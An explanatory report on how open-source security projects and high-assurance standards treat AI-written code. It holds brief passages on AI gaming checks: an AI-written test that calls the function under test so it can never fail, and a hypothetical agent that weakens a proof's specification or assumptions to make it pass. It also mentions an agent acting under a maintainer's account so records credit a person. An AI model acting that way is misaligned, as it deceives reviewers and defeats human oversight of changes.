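Replacing digital signatures, which prove that a computer or a file is genuine, is harder. A new signature method doesn't protect people whose software still trusts the old one, because an attacker can forge the old kind of signature instead. Maintainers therefore have to add the new method, wait for others to adopt it, and then remove the old one, which may cut off anyone who hasn't upgraded.

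The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, started at once. *Cryptography changes in OpenSSH (in OpenBSD -current)* (rueda, 2026) lists their changes from 3 and 4 December. They changed the default type for new keys to a larger curve and put a hybrid signature at the top of the order of preference, each by editing only one file. They also edited 19 files to add a second, stronger hybrid, which they have not yet turned on by default. The record of each change includes another developer's approval.

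Other projects had begun earlier. OpenSSL's September test release included faster post-quantum code (Markovic, 2026, *OpenSSL's new alpha build speeds up post-quantum crypto*). Some of the remaining delay has little to do with writing code. Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) sets a target of early February 2027 for offering websites post-quantum certificates, but the date depends partly on browser makers and the programs that decide which certificate issuers to trust. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration will cost more than a planned one and can take important systems offline.

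None of this work requires an agent, though agents can help with parts of it. In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda's implementation of ML-DSA, one of the new signature methods, was failing to verify signatures (Valsorda 2025). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the cause faster than he thought he would have. He could easily check the answer because the code had failed visibly. If it had verified every signature correctly but leaked its secret key, neither he nor the agent would have had such a clear place to start.

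## The rules security-critical projects have adopted

Many maintainers have published policies on how people may use AI in their projects. A few projects that protect backups or internet traffic ban AI-written code. But most policies researchers have counted allow it, and so do several projects where a defect could do enormous harm, including OpenSSL, Firefox and Chromium.

### How common bans are

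In the largest count, Hora and colleagues classified 281 policies and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, while 14.9% forbid it.

The researchers began with the 2,000 most-starred active projects on GitHub and searched three kinds of file: dedicated AI policies, contributor guides that mention AI, and instruction files for coding agents that contain the word "policy". They found 245 projects this way, then added 36 well-known projects and organizations, including the Linux kernel and LLVM.

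The percentages therefore describe only projects with a written policy, about 12% of the 2,000. Even if all 42 bans came from those 2,000 projects, they would cover 2.1% of the group.

The search will have missed some policies, such as those that projects publish only on their websites. It would also miss a file like the one in the backup tool borgmatic, with a rule against agents changing the code but no mention of the word "policy". Because Hora and colleagues chose projects mainly by popularity, their figures can't show whether critical projects are stricter than others.

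Permission usually comes with conditions. In 67.3% of the policies, contributors must be closely involved, for example by reviewing, understanding and testing what they submit. Only three policies accept fully automated work. Just 26 explicitly ban autonomous agents, but a rule that contributors must understand their code has much the same effect as a ban.

More than two-thirds of the policies don't cover AI in bug or security reports, while 44 permit it and 41 forbid it. Some of the 41 may still accept reports of flaws that an AI found. Hora and colleagues give the example of Bitcoin, whose developers want people to describe a problem in their own words.

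These counts go out of date quickly. Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 dedicated policy files. Maintainers had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half of the 92. The study quotes a rule from Meilisearch, a search engine, that required contributors to disclose any use of AI. By 11 November, Meilisearch was refusing all AI-generated content from outside contributors, according to Open Source Says No, a catalogue of bans.

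A smaller survey, *To Ban or not to Ban* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), found a higher share of bans. It covered the policies of 67 prominent projects as of February 2026. Yang and colleagues judged that 14 (20.9%) mainly tried to keep AI-generated work out, 40 accepted it under special conditions, and 13 relied on the quality rules they applied to everyone. But they found almost half of these projects by following links from one policy to another, and they weren't trying to estimate how common bans are. Strict policies may well link to each other, since projects borrow their wording. Servo, a browser engine, based its ban on one from Gentoo, a version of Linux, and Servo's ban inspired those of two other projects.

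### Cryptography

OpenSSL accepts AI-written code if the contributor has reviewed it, named the tool and model in the commit message, and signed a new contributor license agreement, the contract that gives OpenSSL the right to distribute the work. The rules apply to OpenSSL's own developers as well as outside contributors. They cover any non-trivial use of AI, but contributors don't have to declare a spell-check or the completion of a single line.

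OpenSSL's stated reasons for the new agreement are mostly legal. The old agreement assumed that the contributor was the author and could license the copyright, but in most countries work generated entirely by AI has no copyright to license. Under the new agreement, contributors don't claim to own such code, and OpenSSL accepts it on that basis. They also declare that they understand the AI's output and that, to the best of their knowledge, it doesn't infringe anyone else's rights.

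QEMU runs virtual machines, simulated computers that often have to be kept apart from the real one for security. Its developers have the same legal worry, as they consider the copyright status of AI-generated content unsettled, but they decline any contribution they believe contains it. OpenTitan, a project that designs open-source security chips, is closer to OpenSSL's approach. Its policy, *GenAI tools*, allows contributors to use AI, but they have to check that the tool's terms are compatible with the project's license and get permission for any copyrighted material in the output.

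OpenSSL has no stricter rule for its most sensitive code. A change to the random number generator needs the same declaration and human review as a change to a manual page. The exemption for trivial help is also riskier in a library like this, where a tiny change can break security. Debian once made OpenSSL's keys guessable by removing one crucial line. OpenSSL does tell contributors to declare AI use when in doubt.

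### Password managers

Some press coverage has misreported KeePassXC's policy. In Linuxiac's *KeePassXC Clarifies AI Policy*, Borisov wrote that the developers merge no AI-generated code and that the program "remains fully human-written". He made the same claim in a Linux Today article with the same title (Borisov, 2025), so the second article is not independent confirmation.

The claim is wrong. In the forum thread *Is KeePassXC still trustworthy if they are allowing AI generated contributions?*, users quote the developers' blog post, which says they use AI for extra code reviews and to create pull requests that fix simple problems or add boilerplate and tests. Linuxiac's article even describes how Copilot drafts a small change, which maintainers then correct, review and merge. The mistake may come from the developers' promise that KeePassXC will never have AI features, which is about what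 the program does, not how they write it.

Five people can merge changes to KeePassXC, and if one of them wrote the change, another has to review it. Linuxiac also reports that the developers won't use AI on cryptography or other security-critical parts. A maintainer in the forum discussion was less absolute, writing that the team changes critical core components only with good reason and "particular scrutiny", whether the change comes from a person or an AI. Both statements could be true if the developers don't use AI on cryptography themselves but judge outsiders' changes on their merits.

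Bitwarden, another password manager, describes much broader use of AI in its contributor guide, *AI*. The company's main AI tool is Anthropic's Claude, which automatically reviews each pull request once it is ready. Bitwarden's engineers must still review and approve every change. The guide has no rule about disclosure.

Bitwarden's extra rules for sensitive code cover the instructions that agents receive. Developers can write reusable instructions that teach Claude a particular job. If the job involves vault data, logins or cryptography, the instructions must use Bitwarden's security terms and restate its zero-knowledge principle, which is that the company can't read customers' vaults. Developers have to repeat this because Claude can hand part of a job to a second agent, which doesn't receive the project's general instructions. The experts responsible for each area control these reusable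 instructions, and Bitwarden wants people to review changes to them as seriously as changes to code.

### Browsers

Four browser projects have adopted very different rules.

Servo has the strictest. Its contributors may not use AI to generate code, documentation, bug reports or even comments. A developer with the username delan (2024), in *CONTRIBUTING*, proposed the ban in May 2024 and gave four reasons:

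- AI makes it easy to send reviewers a lot of plausible code that the contributor hasn't tested and doesn't understand.
- Nobody can be sure that the code is correct or secure, and a browser engine has to withstand attacks.
- The code may copy copyrighted work.
- AI companies use too much energy and water, exploit workers, and help other employers justify layoffs.

Another developer, gterzian, objected that Servo couldn't enforce a ban and proposed allowing AI-generated code if the contributor had made reasonable efforts to check it. delan answered that checking a tool's output is a weaker safeguard than writing the code, because the person has to resist the temptation to accept it as correct. gterzian replied that people write subtle bugs too, and might be more critical of generated code because they have no emotional attachment to it. gterzian thought Servo's only actual problem had been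 badly prepared pull requests, which reviewers could recognize whether or not AI had written them. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people missed silent defects, fits delan's view better.

Servo's steering committee later voted to relax the ban. In *generative ai in servo* (2025), a committee member who had helped write the policy calls that vote a mistake and reports that many people responded by saying they would stop donating or contributing. One argument was that people often need Firefox but nobody needs Servo, so Servo can hold itself to a higher standard. The ban was still in place on 12 October 2026, according to Open Source Says No.

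Mozilla's *Firefox AI Coding Policy* lets contributors use AI as long as they review every change themselves and can explain it. Mozilla wants its reviewers to double-check a person's work rather than a tool's output. The policy doesn't require contributors to disclose AI use, but it bars them from putting security-sensitive information into prompts for outside AI tools. It also discourages using AI to fix the easy bugs that Mozilla sets aside to teach newcomers the code.

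Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, has similar rules and penalties for breaking them. Committers, the people whose approval a change needs, can lose that status if they submit changes they don't understand. Two committers must review each change, and an author who is a committer counts as one. An agent may submit a change, but the person running it must reply to any comments from human reviewers. Disclosing AI use is optional.

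Chromium's developers were worried about reviewers' workload. Byers (2025) told them in *AI coding policy* that reviewers were starting to see more changes and, in some cases, worse ones. In April 2026, Ravichandran (2026) announced a further rule in *Committer Requirements regarding AI code*. Committers must show through their patches that they can produce good code themselves, even if they used AI for the first version.

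Ladybird, a new browser, restricts who can submit code rather than which tools they use. Kling (2026), in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, announced on 5 June that only the project's maintainers could submit code from then on, and that the project would close all open public pull requests. The maintainers use AI every day. Kling explains that a large patch used to be reasonable evidence of good faith because it took a lot of work, but AI has made such patches easy to produce. Attackers have patiently earned the trust of open-source maintainers before, and they would need only one well-hidden vulnerability in a browser.

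Ladybird no longer accepts any code from strangers, but a survey that recorded only whether projects allow AI-written code would count it as permissive. RedMonk, an industry research firm, created a separate section for projects with closed or restricted pull requests when it added Ladybird's new policy to *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, its survey of 86 organizations.

### Internet infrastructure and backups

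NLnet Labs develops software for the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Its *LLM Policy*, revised on 26 June 2026, requires people to write all code and documentation themselves. Vulnerability and bug reports may still include a fix suggested by AI, because the fix can help the developers find the cause. The person sending the report must first verify the problem and its severity, and must disclose the use of AI.

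NLnet Labs' developers can therefore study an AI's suggested fix before writing their own. The developers of stb, a collection of small C and C++ libraries that includes an image decoder, refuse even bug reports that an AI has reviewed or analyzed. The asymmetry argument is a strong objection to that rule.

borgmatic manages backups that another program, Borg, creates. Its *AGENTS.md*, an instruction file for coding agents, tells people not to use agents to modify the code because borgmatic "must remain handwritten by humans" to keep its place as trusted backup software. *Add a policy about the use of generative AI*, the change that introduced the rule, also says that the developers would lose the understanding they need to maintain the program if AI did much of the work. People may still use AI to explore the code and answer questions about it. The ban covers only borgmatic's own code, so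 it gives no assurance about Borg.

### Does strictness follow criticality?

The table compares the nine policies.

| Project | AI-written code | Autonomous agents | Disclosure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | Yes, under a new contributor agreement | No, a person must review the work before submitting it | Required in the commit message | Copyright, security, code quality |
| KeePassXC | Yes, mainly small changes | Copilot may draft changes, but maintainers review them before merging | Required, according to a user in the forum thread | Careful review matters more than who wrote the code |
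| Bitwarden | Yes | No specific rule, but its engineers must approve every change | No rule | Productivity, with people making the final decisions |
| Servo | No | No | Not applicable | Reviewers' time, correctness and security, copyright, ethics |
| Firefox | Yes | No, the author must review the work before submitting it | No rule | AI-written code can look right and be wrong, so a person must answer for it |
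| Chromium | Yes | An agent may submit a change, but a person must understand it first | Optional | Reviewers' time, code quality, security |
| Ladybird | Yes, but only from maintainers | No specific rule, but the maintainers answer for every change | No rule | Trust, responsibility, browser security |
| NLnet Labs | No, except suggested fixes in reports | No | Required in reports and discussions | Respect for the developers' time; no reason given for the code ban |
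| borgmatic | No | May read the code but not change it | Not applicable | Users' trust, developers' understanding of the code |

Three of the nine projects ban AI-written code, a higher share than the 14.9% that Hora and colleagues found. But this doesn't show that critical projects are stricter, because nine projects drawn at random from Hora and colleagues' sample would include three or more bans about one time in seven, and these nine weren't chosen at random.

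The browsers are a better test of whether more critical projects have stricter rules, because they all do the same job. Firefox and Chromium allow AI-written code and Servo bans it, even though far more people depend on Firefox and Chromium. The argument that Servo can ban AI-written code because nobody needs Servo reverses the usual logic that more important projects need stricter rules.

Bans are also common in software where a mistake would matter much less. Open Source Says No lists two games, two tools for making games, a music player, a programming course, and a directory of Claude add-ons whose maintainers no longer accept AI-assisted pull requests because they were getting too many. Yang and colleagues similarly found that, among their 67 projects, a project's field affects which problems it meets first but doesn't reliably predict its approach.

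Criticality has a clearer influence within individual projects. KeePassXC's maintainers take extra care with core components, and Bitwarden gives agents special instructions for working on vault data. Kling linked Ladybird's new rule to its plan to release a browser to real users, so the project became stricter as the possible harm grew.

The game engine Godot has made one of the most explicit attempts to define risky code. According to Hora and colleagues, its policy distinguishes substantial from trivial code by size, complexity, the contributor's experience, the part of the program affected and the risk of merging the change. Godot presumes anything under 15 lines is trivial unless someone shows otherwise. A cryptographic library couldn't safely copy that threshold, because Debian's mistake affected only two lines.

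All nine projects expect a person to take responsibility for each change, even if AI wrote it. None has a policy that lets agents' work reach users without a person's approval. But the policies can't show how carefully people read the changes, and most of the projects that allow AI-written code have no way to check.

Disclosure rules could help researchers find out whether AI-assisted changes cause more problems. OpenSSL's labels will show which commits involved AI and which model the contributor used, though not how much of the work it did. The maintainers of requests, the Python library, allow AI but tell contributors to remove any credit to it and take ownership of every line. That makes responsibility clear but removes the record someone would need to trace a defect to an agent.

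### Which reasons would outlast better agents

If agents wrote flawless code that did exactly what people asked for, some of the reasons for restricting them would disappear, but others would remain or become stronger.

If agents became reliable enough to write flawless code, most of the worry about correctness and security would disappear. That worry is also the best justification for stricter rules for critical software, since a hidden mistake in a browser engine can do far more damage than one in a game. But maintainers would need good evidence that agents had become that reliable, and until they had it, they would have to review even flawless code as carefully as any other.

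People disagree about whether AI's mistakes are harder to spot than a person's. A user in the KeePassXC thread argued that reviewers can catch human errors by recognizing the misunderstanding behind them, whereas AI produces code that is meant to look right. The maintainer replied that developers train coding models largely on objective results, such as whether the code passes its tests, and not just on whether people like how it looks. That makes deliberately deceptive code less likely. But the Debian and Heartbleed bugs passed their tests, so training on test results wouldn't necessarily prevent similar mistakes.

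Reviewers would save time if they no longer had to look for defects, but they would still have to decide whether each change belonged in the program. Yang and colleagues quote a complaint from Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, about AI-generated pull requests of 1,000 lines that add features nobody requested. Even if such a pull request had no bugs, the maintainers might not want it, because they would have to support the feature for years. Better agents would probably lead to more of these pull requests. Projects could help reviewers without banning AI-written code by limiting the number and size of pull requests and by requiring contributors to discuss new features first.

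Better programming by agents would not solve the copyright problem, because an agent can produce perfect code by copying someone else's. New laws, court rulings or better tools for detecting copies could settle it. The projects don't agree on who bears the risk. delan thought Servo itself might be liable for infringement. gterzian replied that Servo's license disclaims any warranty, so the risk falls on the people who use the code and perhaps on contributors who misstate where it came from.

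Better code wouldn't resolve the ethical objections, such as those to how AI companies treat workers. The objection about layoffs could even become stronger, because better agents could replace more programmers.

Copyright and ethical objections to AI-generated code apply equally to all software, so they don't justify treating critical software differently. Copied code infringes the same rights in a music player as in a password manager, and generating it takes the same energy. A project can ban AI on those grounds, but such a ban isn't evidence that security-critical software needs special protection.

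Ladybird's reason is specific to critical software. A contributor who wants to plant a vulnerability can first use an agent to produce dozens of excellent patches and earn the maintainers' trust. This threat would grow as agents improved, because better patches earn trust faster. An agent that does exactly what people request would also write the vulnerability if the attacker got past its safeguards. But this is a reason to be careful about who contributes, and a ban on AI-written code would do little to stop someone who is already prepared to lie.

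borgmatic's worry about losing understanding would also remain, at least in part. If agents wrote most of a backup tool, the developers might no longer know it well enough to judge whether a proposed change was wise, or to repair it if their agent became unavailable or too expensive. The same concern applies to any software, but the consequences are worse when users need a repair urgently to recover their files. Developers could reduce the risk by writing some of the code themselves and making sure that at least two people can explain each important part. A ban is simpler to state, and it may also reassure users, some of whom turned on rsync's maintainer when they saw Claude's name in the commits.

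## What high-assurance standards require of code and its authors

High-assurance standards require evidence that software works, and they require more evidence when a failure could do more harm. An airliner's maker, for example, must produce this evidence before regulators certify the plane. Most projects that accept AI-written code instead rely on a person having read it carefully, and they can't check whether anyone did.

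These standards specify the evidence required for critical code, and their rules about people mostly concern who checks the code and who may change it. They mostly don't restrict who may write it, so they offer little precedent for barring agents from doing so.

### How DO-178C grades aircraft software

DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in 2011, is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), a company may use another method if it can show that the result is equally safe.

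Engineers first work out what would happen if a piece of software failed. The worst outcome determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet. An objective is something they must demonstrate, such as that the source code meets its detailed requirements. The examples in the table come from Aerospace Testing International, a trade magazine.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Example | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
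|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | Flight controls | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | Brakes | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Flight management | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | Maintenance data recorder | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | In-flight entertainment | 0 | 0 |

The biggest step is from level D to level C. At level D, developers test whether the software meets its general requirements, but the source code has to be verified only at level C and above.

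Developers also have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement.

Tracing requirements to code would probably have exposed Heartbleed. RFC 6520, the technical standard for the heartbeat feature, required programs to discard any message whose stated length was too large. OpenSSL had no code for that rule, so an engineer trying to link the two would have found the gap. Tracing code back to requirements also exposes any feature an agent adds that nobody requested, which the developers must then remove or justify.

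When a company modifies approved software, EASA expects it to analyze what the change affects and what its engineers need to verify again. Under such a rule, the Debian maintainer who deleted two lines of code to silence warnings would first have had to establish what those lines did.

The standard's main rule about people is that someone other than the author must carry out any independent check. The rule doesn't restrict who the author can be.

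### Four tests instead of eight

DO-178C also requires more thorough testing at higher levels. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

Suppose a password manager opens the vault if "(A and B) or C" is true, where A means the master password is correct, B means the user's key file is present, and C means the user has entered a valid recovery code. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

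| Test | A: password correct | B: key file present | C: recovery code valid | Vault opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the password and give different results, so the password can change the result by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the key file, and tests 3 and 4 for the recovery code. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2<sup>n</sup>. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

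Four tests can still miss a mistake. If a programmer misplaces the parentheses and writes "A and (B or C)", the program still passes all four tests, and the tests fully cover the faulty version too. But a user who has forgotten the master password can't get in with the recovery code, though that is presumably what the recovery code is for. Changing test 4 to a wrong password, a key file and a valid recovery code would catch the error.

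DO-178C reduces the risk of missing tests by requiring developers to derive tests from the requirements. For example, a requirement that the recovery code must work without the password leads directly to a test of that case. Engineers measure coverage afterward to find code that those tests didn't exercise. If an agent instead reads the code and writes tests until coverage reaches 100%, its tests may only confirm the code's existing behavior, even where that behavior violates the requirements.

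*Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an extreme example in which an AI-written test for a temperature sensor calculates the expected answer by calling the function it is supposed to test. The two answers always match, so the test can never fail, but it still counts toward coverage.

### When a tool needs qualification

For decades, aircraft companies have used programs that write code, such as compilers and tools that turn diagrams of a control system into source code. A company can qualify such a tool by assembling evidence that the tool is trustworthy enough for a particular job. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, explains how.

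Many tools never need this. Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, lists three questions from FAA guidance on the previous version of the standard:

1. Can the tool put an error into the aircraft's software, or fail to detect one?
2. Will the tool's output go without the verification that the standard requires?
3. Does the tool eliminate, reduce or automate a step that the standard requires?

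A tool needs qualification only if the answers to all three questions are yes. For a coding agent that writes flight software, the first and third answers are clearly yes. The second is no if engineers verify the agent's code as thoroughly as the standard demands, and in that case they don't have to qualify the agent.

The current standard works the same way, according to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. EASA (2026) applied the principle to AI in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. It said that tools may not require qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified", and that otherwise the qualification should match the risk. EASA chose the word "may" because it wants each field of aviation to apply its own test.

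Full verification includes reviewing and testing the code against its requirements and measuring coverage, all to the standard required for the software's level, which is much more than a GitHub approval involves.

If nobody verifies a tool's output, the tool's job and the software's level determine how strictly the tool must be qualified. The strictest tool qualification level, TQL-1, is nearly as rigorous as the testing of level A software. The first column below applies DO-178C's three criteria to an agent.

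| What the agent does, with nobody verifying the result | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code that becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and the company relies on the result to drop other checks as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software in place of a person | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

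It is hard to see how a language model could reach TQL-1. Seres considers qualifying one under DO-330 "currently not feasible". His company sells an alternative, but there are good reasons to agree with him. Companies can't trace a model's billions of numerical settings to written requirements. An agent may give different answers to the same request, and engineers often say that only deterministic tools can qualify. The supplier may replace the model every few months, and each new version would need a new analysis.

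Even with conventional development tools, checking the output was often easier than qualifying the tool. Kornecki observes that companies had no incentive to qualify a tool when checking took much less effort and led to the same outcome.

The exemption applies only if someone other than the agent checks its work. If an agent writes the code and the tests and reviews both, nobody has verified its work in the sense the standard requires. GitHub now allows a project to count an AI reviewer's approval as its only review. An aircraft software project that did this would have to qualify that reviewer.

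Using a second agent as the checker helps less than it might seem, especially if both run on the same model. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students write the same program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and two copies of one model have much more in common than two students do.

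### What regulators have decided about AI tools

Regulators have said much more about AI that flies or monitors aircraft than about AI that writes ordinary code. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says existing rules can apply to AI used in development. The AI can't be accountable, and companies remain responsible for their products and for showing compliance, "regardless of how those artifacts are created".

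The FAA suggests that language models might eventually automate software development, testing and tracing with more assurance than people achieve by hand, because people make mistakes in that work too. It also warns that models can invent material or ignore some of the rules. The roadmap makes such automation a high priority for research but doesn't approve any particular tool.

In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI and took comments until 12 August. The new issue mainly extends the paper's guidance to more kinds of AI and to operations with little or no human involvement. A separate proposal from November 2025 would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

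Two sets of draft standards are also relevant:

- ED-324, also called ARP6983, covers aircraft systems "implemented with machine learning", according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It is therefore about AI inside the product. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, as announced in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In June 2026, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* listed publication as planned for the end of the year. ELISA is a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems.
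- ISO/IEC TS 22440 is closer to the subject. BSI, the British standards body, includes the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions" in its scope. It was still a draft in June, according to ELISA, with an appendix on how to classify and qualify AI tools. Its predecessor, a technical report that ISO/IEC (2024) published in January 2024, covers the same uses but only describes methods and risks.

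So an aircraft company that wants to use a coding agent today mostly has to rely on the older principle about verified output. Neither EASA nor the FAA has used these documents to ban AI-written code, even at level A.

### What applies to security software

DO-178C is designed mainly to prevent accidents, but security software must also withstand attackers, who may include a contributor. Four widely used sets of rules address this threat in different ways.

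Common Criteria is an international system for evaluating security products, such as firewalls and smartcards. The developer states what the product is meant to protect and against whom. A licensed laboratory then examines the design, repeats some of the developer's tests, and looks for vulnerabilities itself. Traditional evaluations have seven levels, and the highest requires the developer to present a formal, mathematical description of the design. The American program instead tests products against a fixed list of requirements for each product type.

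Common Criteria regulates people to some extent. From the third assurance level up, developers must document how they protect the product during development, including any checks on staff. At the top two levels, the person who accepts a change into the product can't be the person who made it, and the records must show where each change originated. An agent could write a change under these rules, but the developer would have to control its access and identify its work.

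FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encrypting. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use validated modules. No matter who wrote the code, laboratories run each algorithm on inputs with known answers, check that the module tests itself, and review evidence about its source of random numbers. This review addresses the kind of failure Debian had.

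Validation covers only one version of a module, and only the code inside a boundary the developer draws. At the time of Heartbleed, OpenSSL had a module validated under the previous version of the standard. The heartbeat code was outside the boundary, so the validation did not protect users whose keys leaked. A narrow boundary also has an advantage, because OpenSSL can keep repairing the rest of the library without repeating validation, which has often taken more than a year.

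NIST's Secure Software Development Framework lists practices but has no levels or certificate. It recommends reviewing code for vulnerabilities, testing it, and giving access only to authorized "personnel, tools, services", so it already allows for changes made by programs. In a 2024 companion document for developers of AI models, NIST says it treats human-written and AI-generated code alike because developers should evaluate all code before using it.

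SLSA, a set of supply-chain rules from OpenSSF, comes closest to regulating authorship. Of its four levels for source code, the first requires version control, the second a reliable history of changes, and the third technical controls that the project enforces continuously. The fourth requires two trusted persons, defined as humans, to agree to every change. A trusted developer who writes a change counts as one of the two and needs one reviewer, but a change that an agent submits by itself needs approval from two trusted people.

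SLSA is right to address people as well as code. In 2024 a developer discovered that someone had spent about two years becoming a maintainer of xz, a compression library, and had then hidden a back door in its releases. Ordinary tests wouldn't find a back door, because its author designs it to stay inactive until an attacker uses it.

| Standard | Main evidence | Rules about people |
|---|---|---|
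| DO-178C | Requirements, links from requirements to code and tests, coverage, reviews | Someone other than the author does some of the checking |
| Common Criteria | Design documents, tests, the laboratory's search for vulnerabilities | Controls on access; at the top two levels, one person makes a change and another accepts it |
| FIPS 140-3 | Laboratory tests of the algorithms and the module | None about authorship |
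| NIST's framework | Code reviews, tests, records of the development process | Only authorized people and tools have access |
| SLSA source levels | History of changes, records of reviews | At level 4, two trusted people agree to each change |

None of the five standards bans AI-written code. Their restrictions on people are mostly meant to prevent one person from both making and approving a change, or to keep strangers out. Manji's team found that an agent working through a maintainer's account can defeat both aims, because the records attribute the agent's actions to a person.

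### Why better evidence makes the author matter less

A simple calculation shows how authorship and evidence are related. Suppose a fraction *p* of an author's changes contain a serious defect, and checking catches a fraction *c* of those. The share of changes that reach users with a defect is

p × (1 − c)

In the invented example used earlier, 2% of people's changes and 3% of agents' changes contain a defect. If checking catches half of the defects, the rest reach users in 1% of people's changes and 1.5% of agents' changes. If it catches 99%, the figures fall to 0.02% and 0.03%. Agents' changes are still one and a half times as likely to cause a problem, but the difference is now one change in 10,000.

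This assumes that checking works equally well on both. If agents' defects are harder to see, *c* is lower for agents and the gap is wider. For an attacker who knows the checks, *c* could be close to zero, so SLSA's rule about people makes sense even for a project with excellent tests.

A machine-checked proof brings *c* close to 1 for the properties it covers. The developers write a specification, a mathematical description of what the program should do. They then prove that the program meets it for every input, not just the ones a test would try, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

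HACL*, a cryptographic library built by researchers at the French institute Inria, Microsoft and elsewhere, is a good example. One of its functions multiplies very large numbers for Curve25519, a method of key exchange. The function's specification is short, requiring only that it multiply two numbers and return the remainder after dividing the product by 2<sup>255</sup> − 19.

The fast version is harder to follow. A processor handles 64 bits at a time, so the code stores each 255-bit number in five pieces of 51 bits. It multiplies the pieces separately and adds up the results. Because 2<sup>255</sup> leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by the modulus, the code multiplies anything past the 255th bit by 19 and adds it back at the bottom. At each step it carries digits from one piece to the next, as in long multiplication.

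A mistake in carrying might affect only one input in many billions, and nobody could test all of the about 2<sup>510</sup> pairs of inputs. The proof shows that the fast version matches the specification for every pair, and that every intermediate result fits in the space the code gives it. HACL*'s proofs also rule out reading or writing outside the intended memory, which was the mistake behind Heartbleed.

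Firefox has used Curve25519 code from the HACL* cryptographic library since 2017. Researchers wrote the library in a language made for proofs, and a program translated it into C. Firefox users were therefore relying on machine-written cryptography years before coding agents appeared, and they had little reason to object because their confidence came from the proof.

If an agent writes a new version of the multiplication and the checker accepts the proof, the result is as trustworthy as if a famous cryptographer had written it. The checker rejects a wrong proof, however convincing it looks to a person. This is the strongest argument against rules based on authorship, but it applies only to the properties the proof establishes.

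### What a proof leaves open

The specification may be wrong. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. Researchers showed the next year that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that made the output predictable. Even with a valid proof that it implemented this method correctly, a program would have been unsafe. NIST withdrew the method in 2014. The mathematical weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced raise the same problem.

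A specification can also rest on an assumption that the rest of the system doesn't satisfy. Even if the random number generator in Debian's version of OpenSSL had been fully verified, a proof that assumed unpredictable input would not have applied, because the system supplied only a process ID.

Side channels are another gap. An attacker may be able to work out a key from how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses, even if every answer is correct. HACL*'s developers also prove that their code doesn't choose its path or its memory locations according to secret data, which removes the most common timing leaks. But an ordinary compiler can bring them back, because a proof about source code doesn't cover what the compiler does afterward. In 2024 Antoon Purnal found that the Clang compiler had turned carefully written code in Kyber, a post-quantum method that isn't part of HACL*'s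 code, into code whose timing depended on a secret.

Most of a program that uses a verified library is usually unverified. Attackers could still have read a web server's private key from memory through the faulty heartbeat code, even if the server's encryption had been verified. A password manager could encrypt its vault correctly and then write the master password to a log file. Verified libraries protect only against mistakes in their own code, so rules for agents still matter for the code that handles secrets before and after encryption.

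An agent told to make a proof succeed might weaken the specification or add an assumption that makes the proof trivial. The checker would accept the proof, because it only checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. People therefore need to control changes to the specification and the list of assumptions, just as they need to guard security tests. This is manageable for cryptography, where the specification of one function can be under a hundred lines. A complete specification of how a browser handles web pages would be enormous, and nobody has written one.

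### Whether volunteers can afford any of this

One objection is that these standards suit companies with certification departments, not volunteer projects with one or two active developers. A laboratory evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars or more, and any later version may need another.

Proofs have also taken a lot of work. The team that verified seL4, a small operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, reported in 2009 that its proofs had taken about 20 person-years, including time spent developing methods. At that rate, verifying a 1,000-line library would take one person more than two years.

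Agents should make some of this work cheaper. Seres lists writing tests and tracing requirements among the tasks that language models can at least partly automate. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* advertises a product that combines AI-written code with formal proof and links to requirements. Both sources come from companies with something to sell, so they are evidence that developers are trying this, but not of how much money it saves.

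Proof is the most promising case because failed attempts do little harm. An agent can try a thousand versions of a proof overnight, and the checker will reject the bad ones without taking up a maintainer's time. At curl, by contrast, a person had to read every false report.

The cost of independent checking is harder to reduce. According to Aerospace Testing International, verifying level A software often costs more than writing it. If so, an agent that wrote all the code for free would save less than half of the combined cost. An agent can also draft the tests and the links, but then someone has to check that the tests can fail and the links are correct, and a project with one maintainer has no one else to do that.

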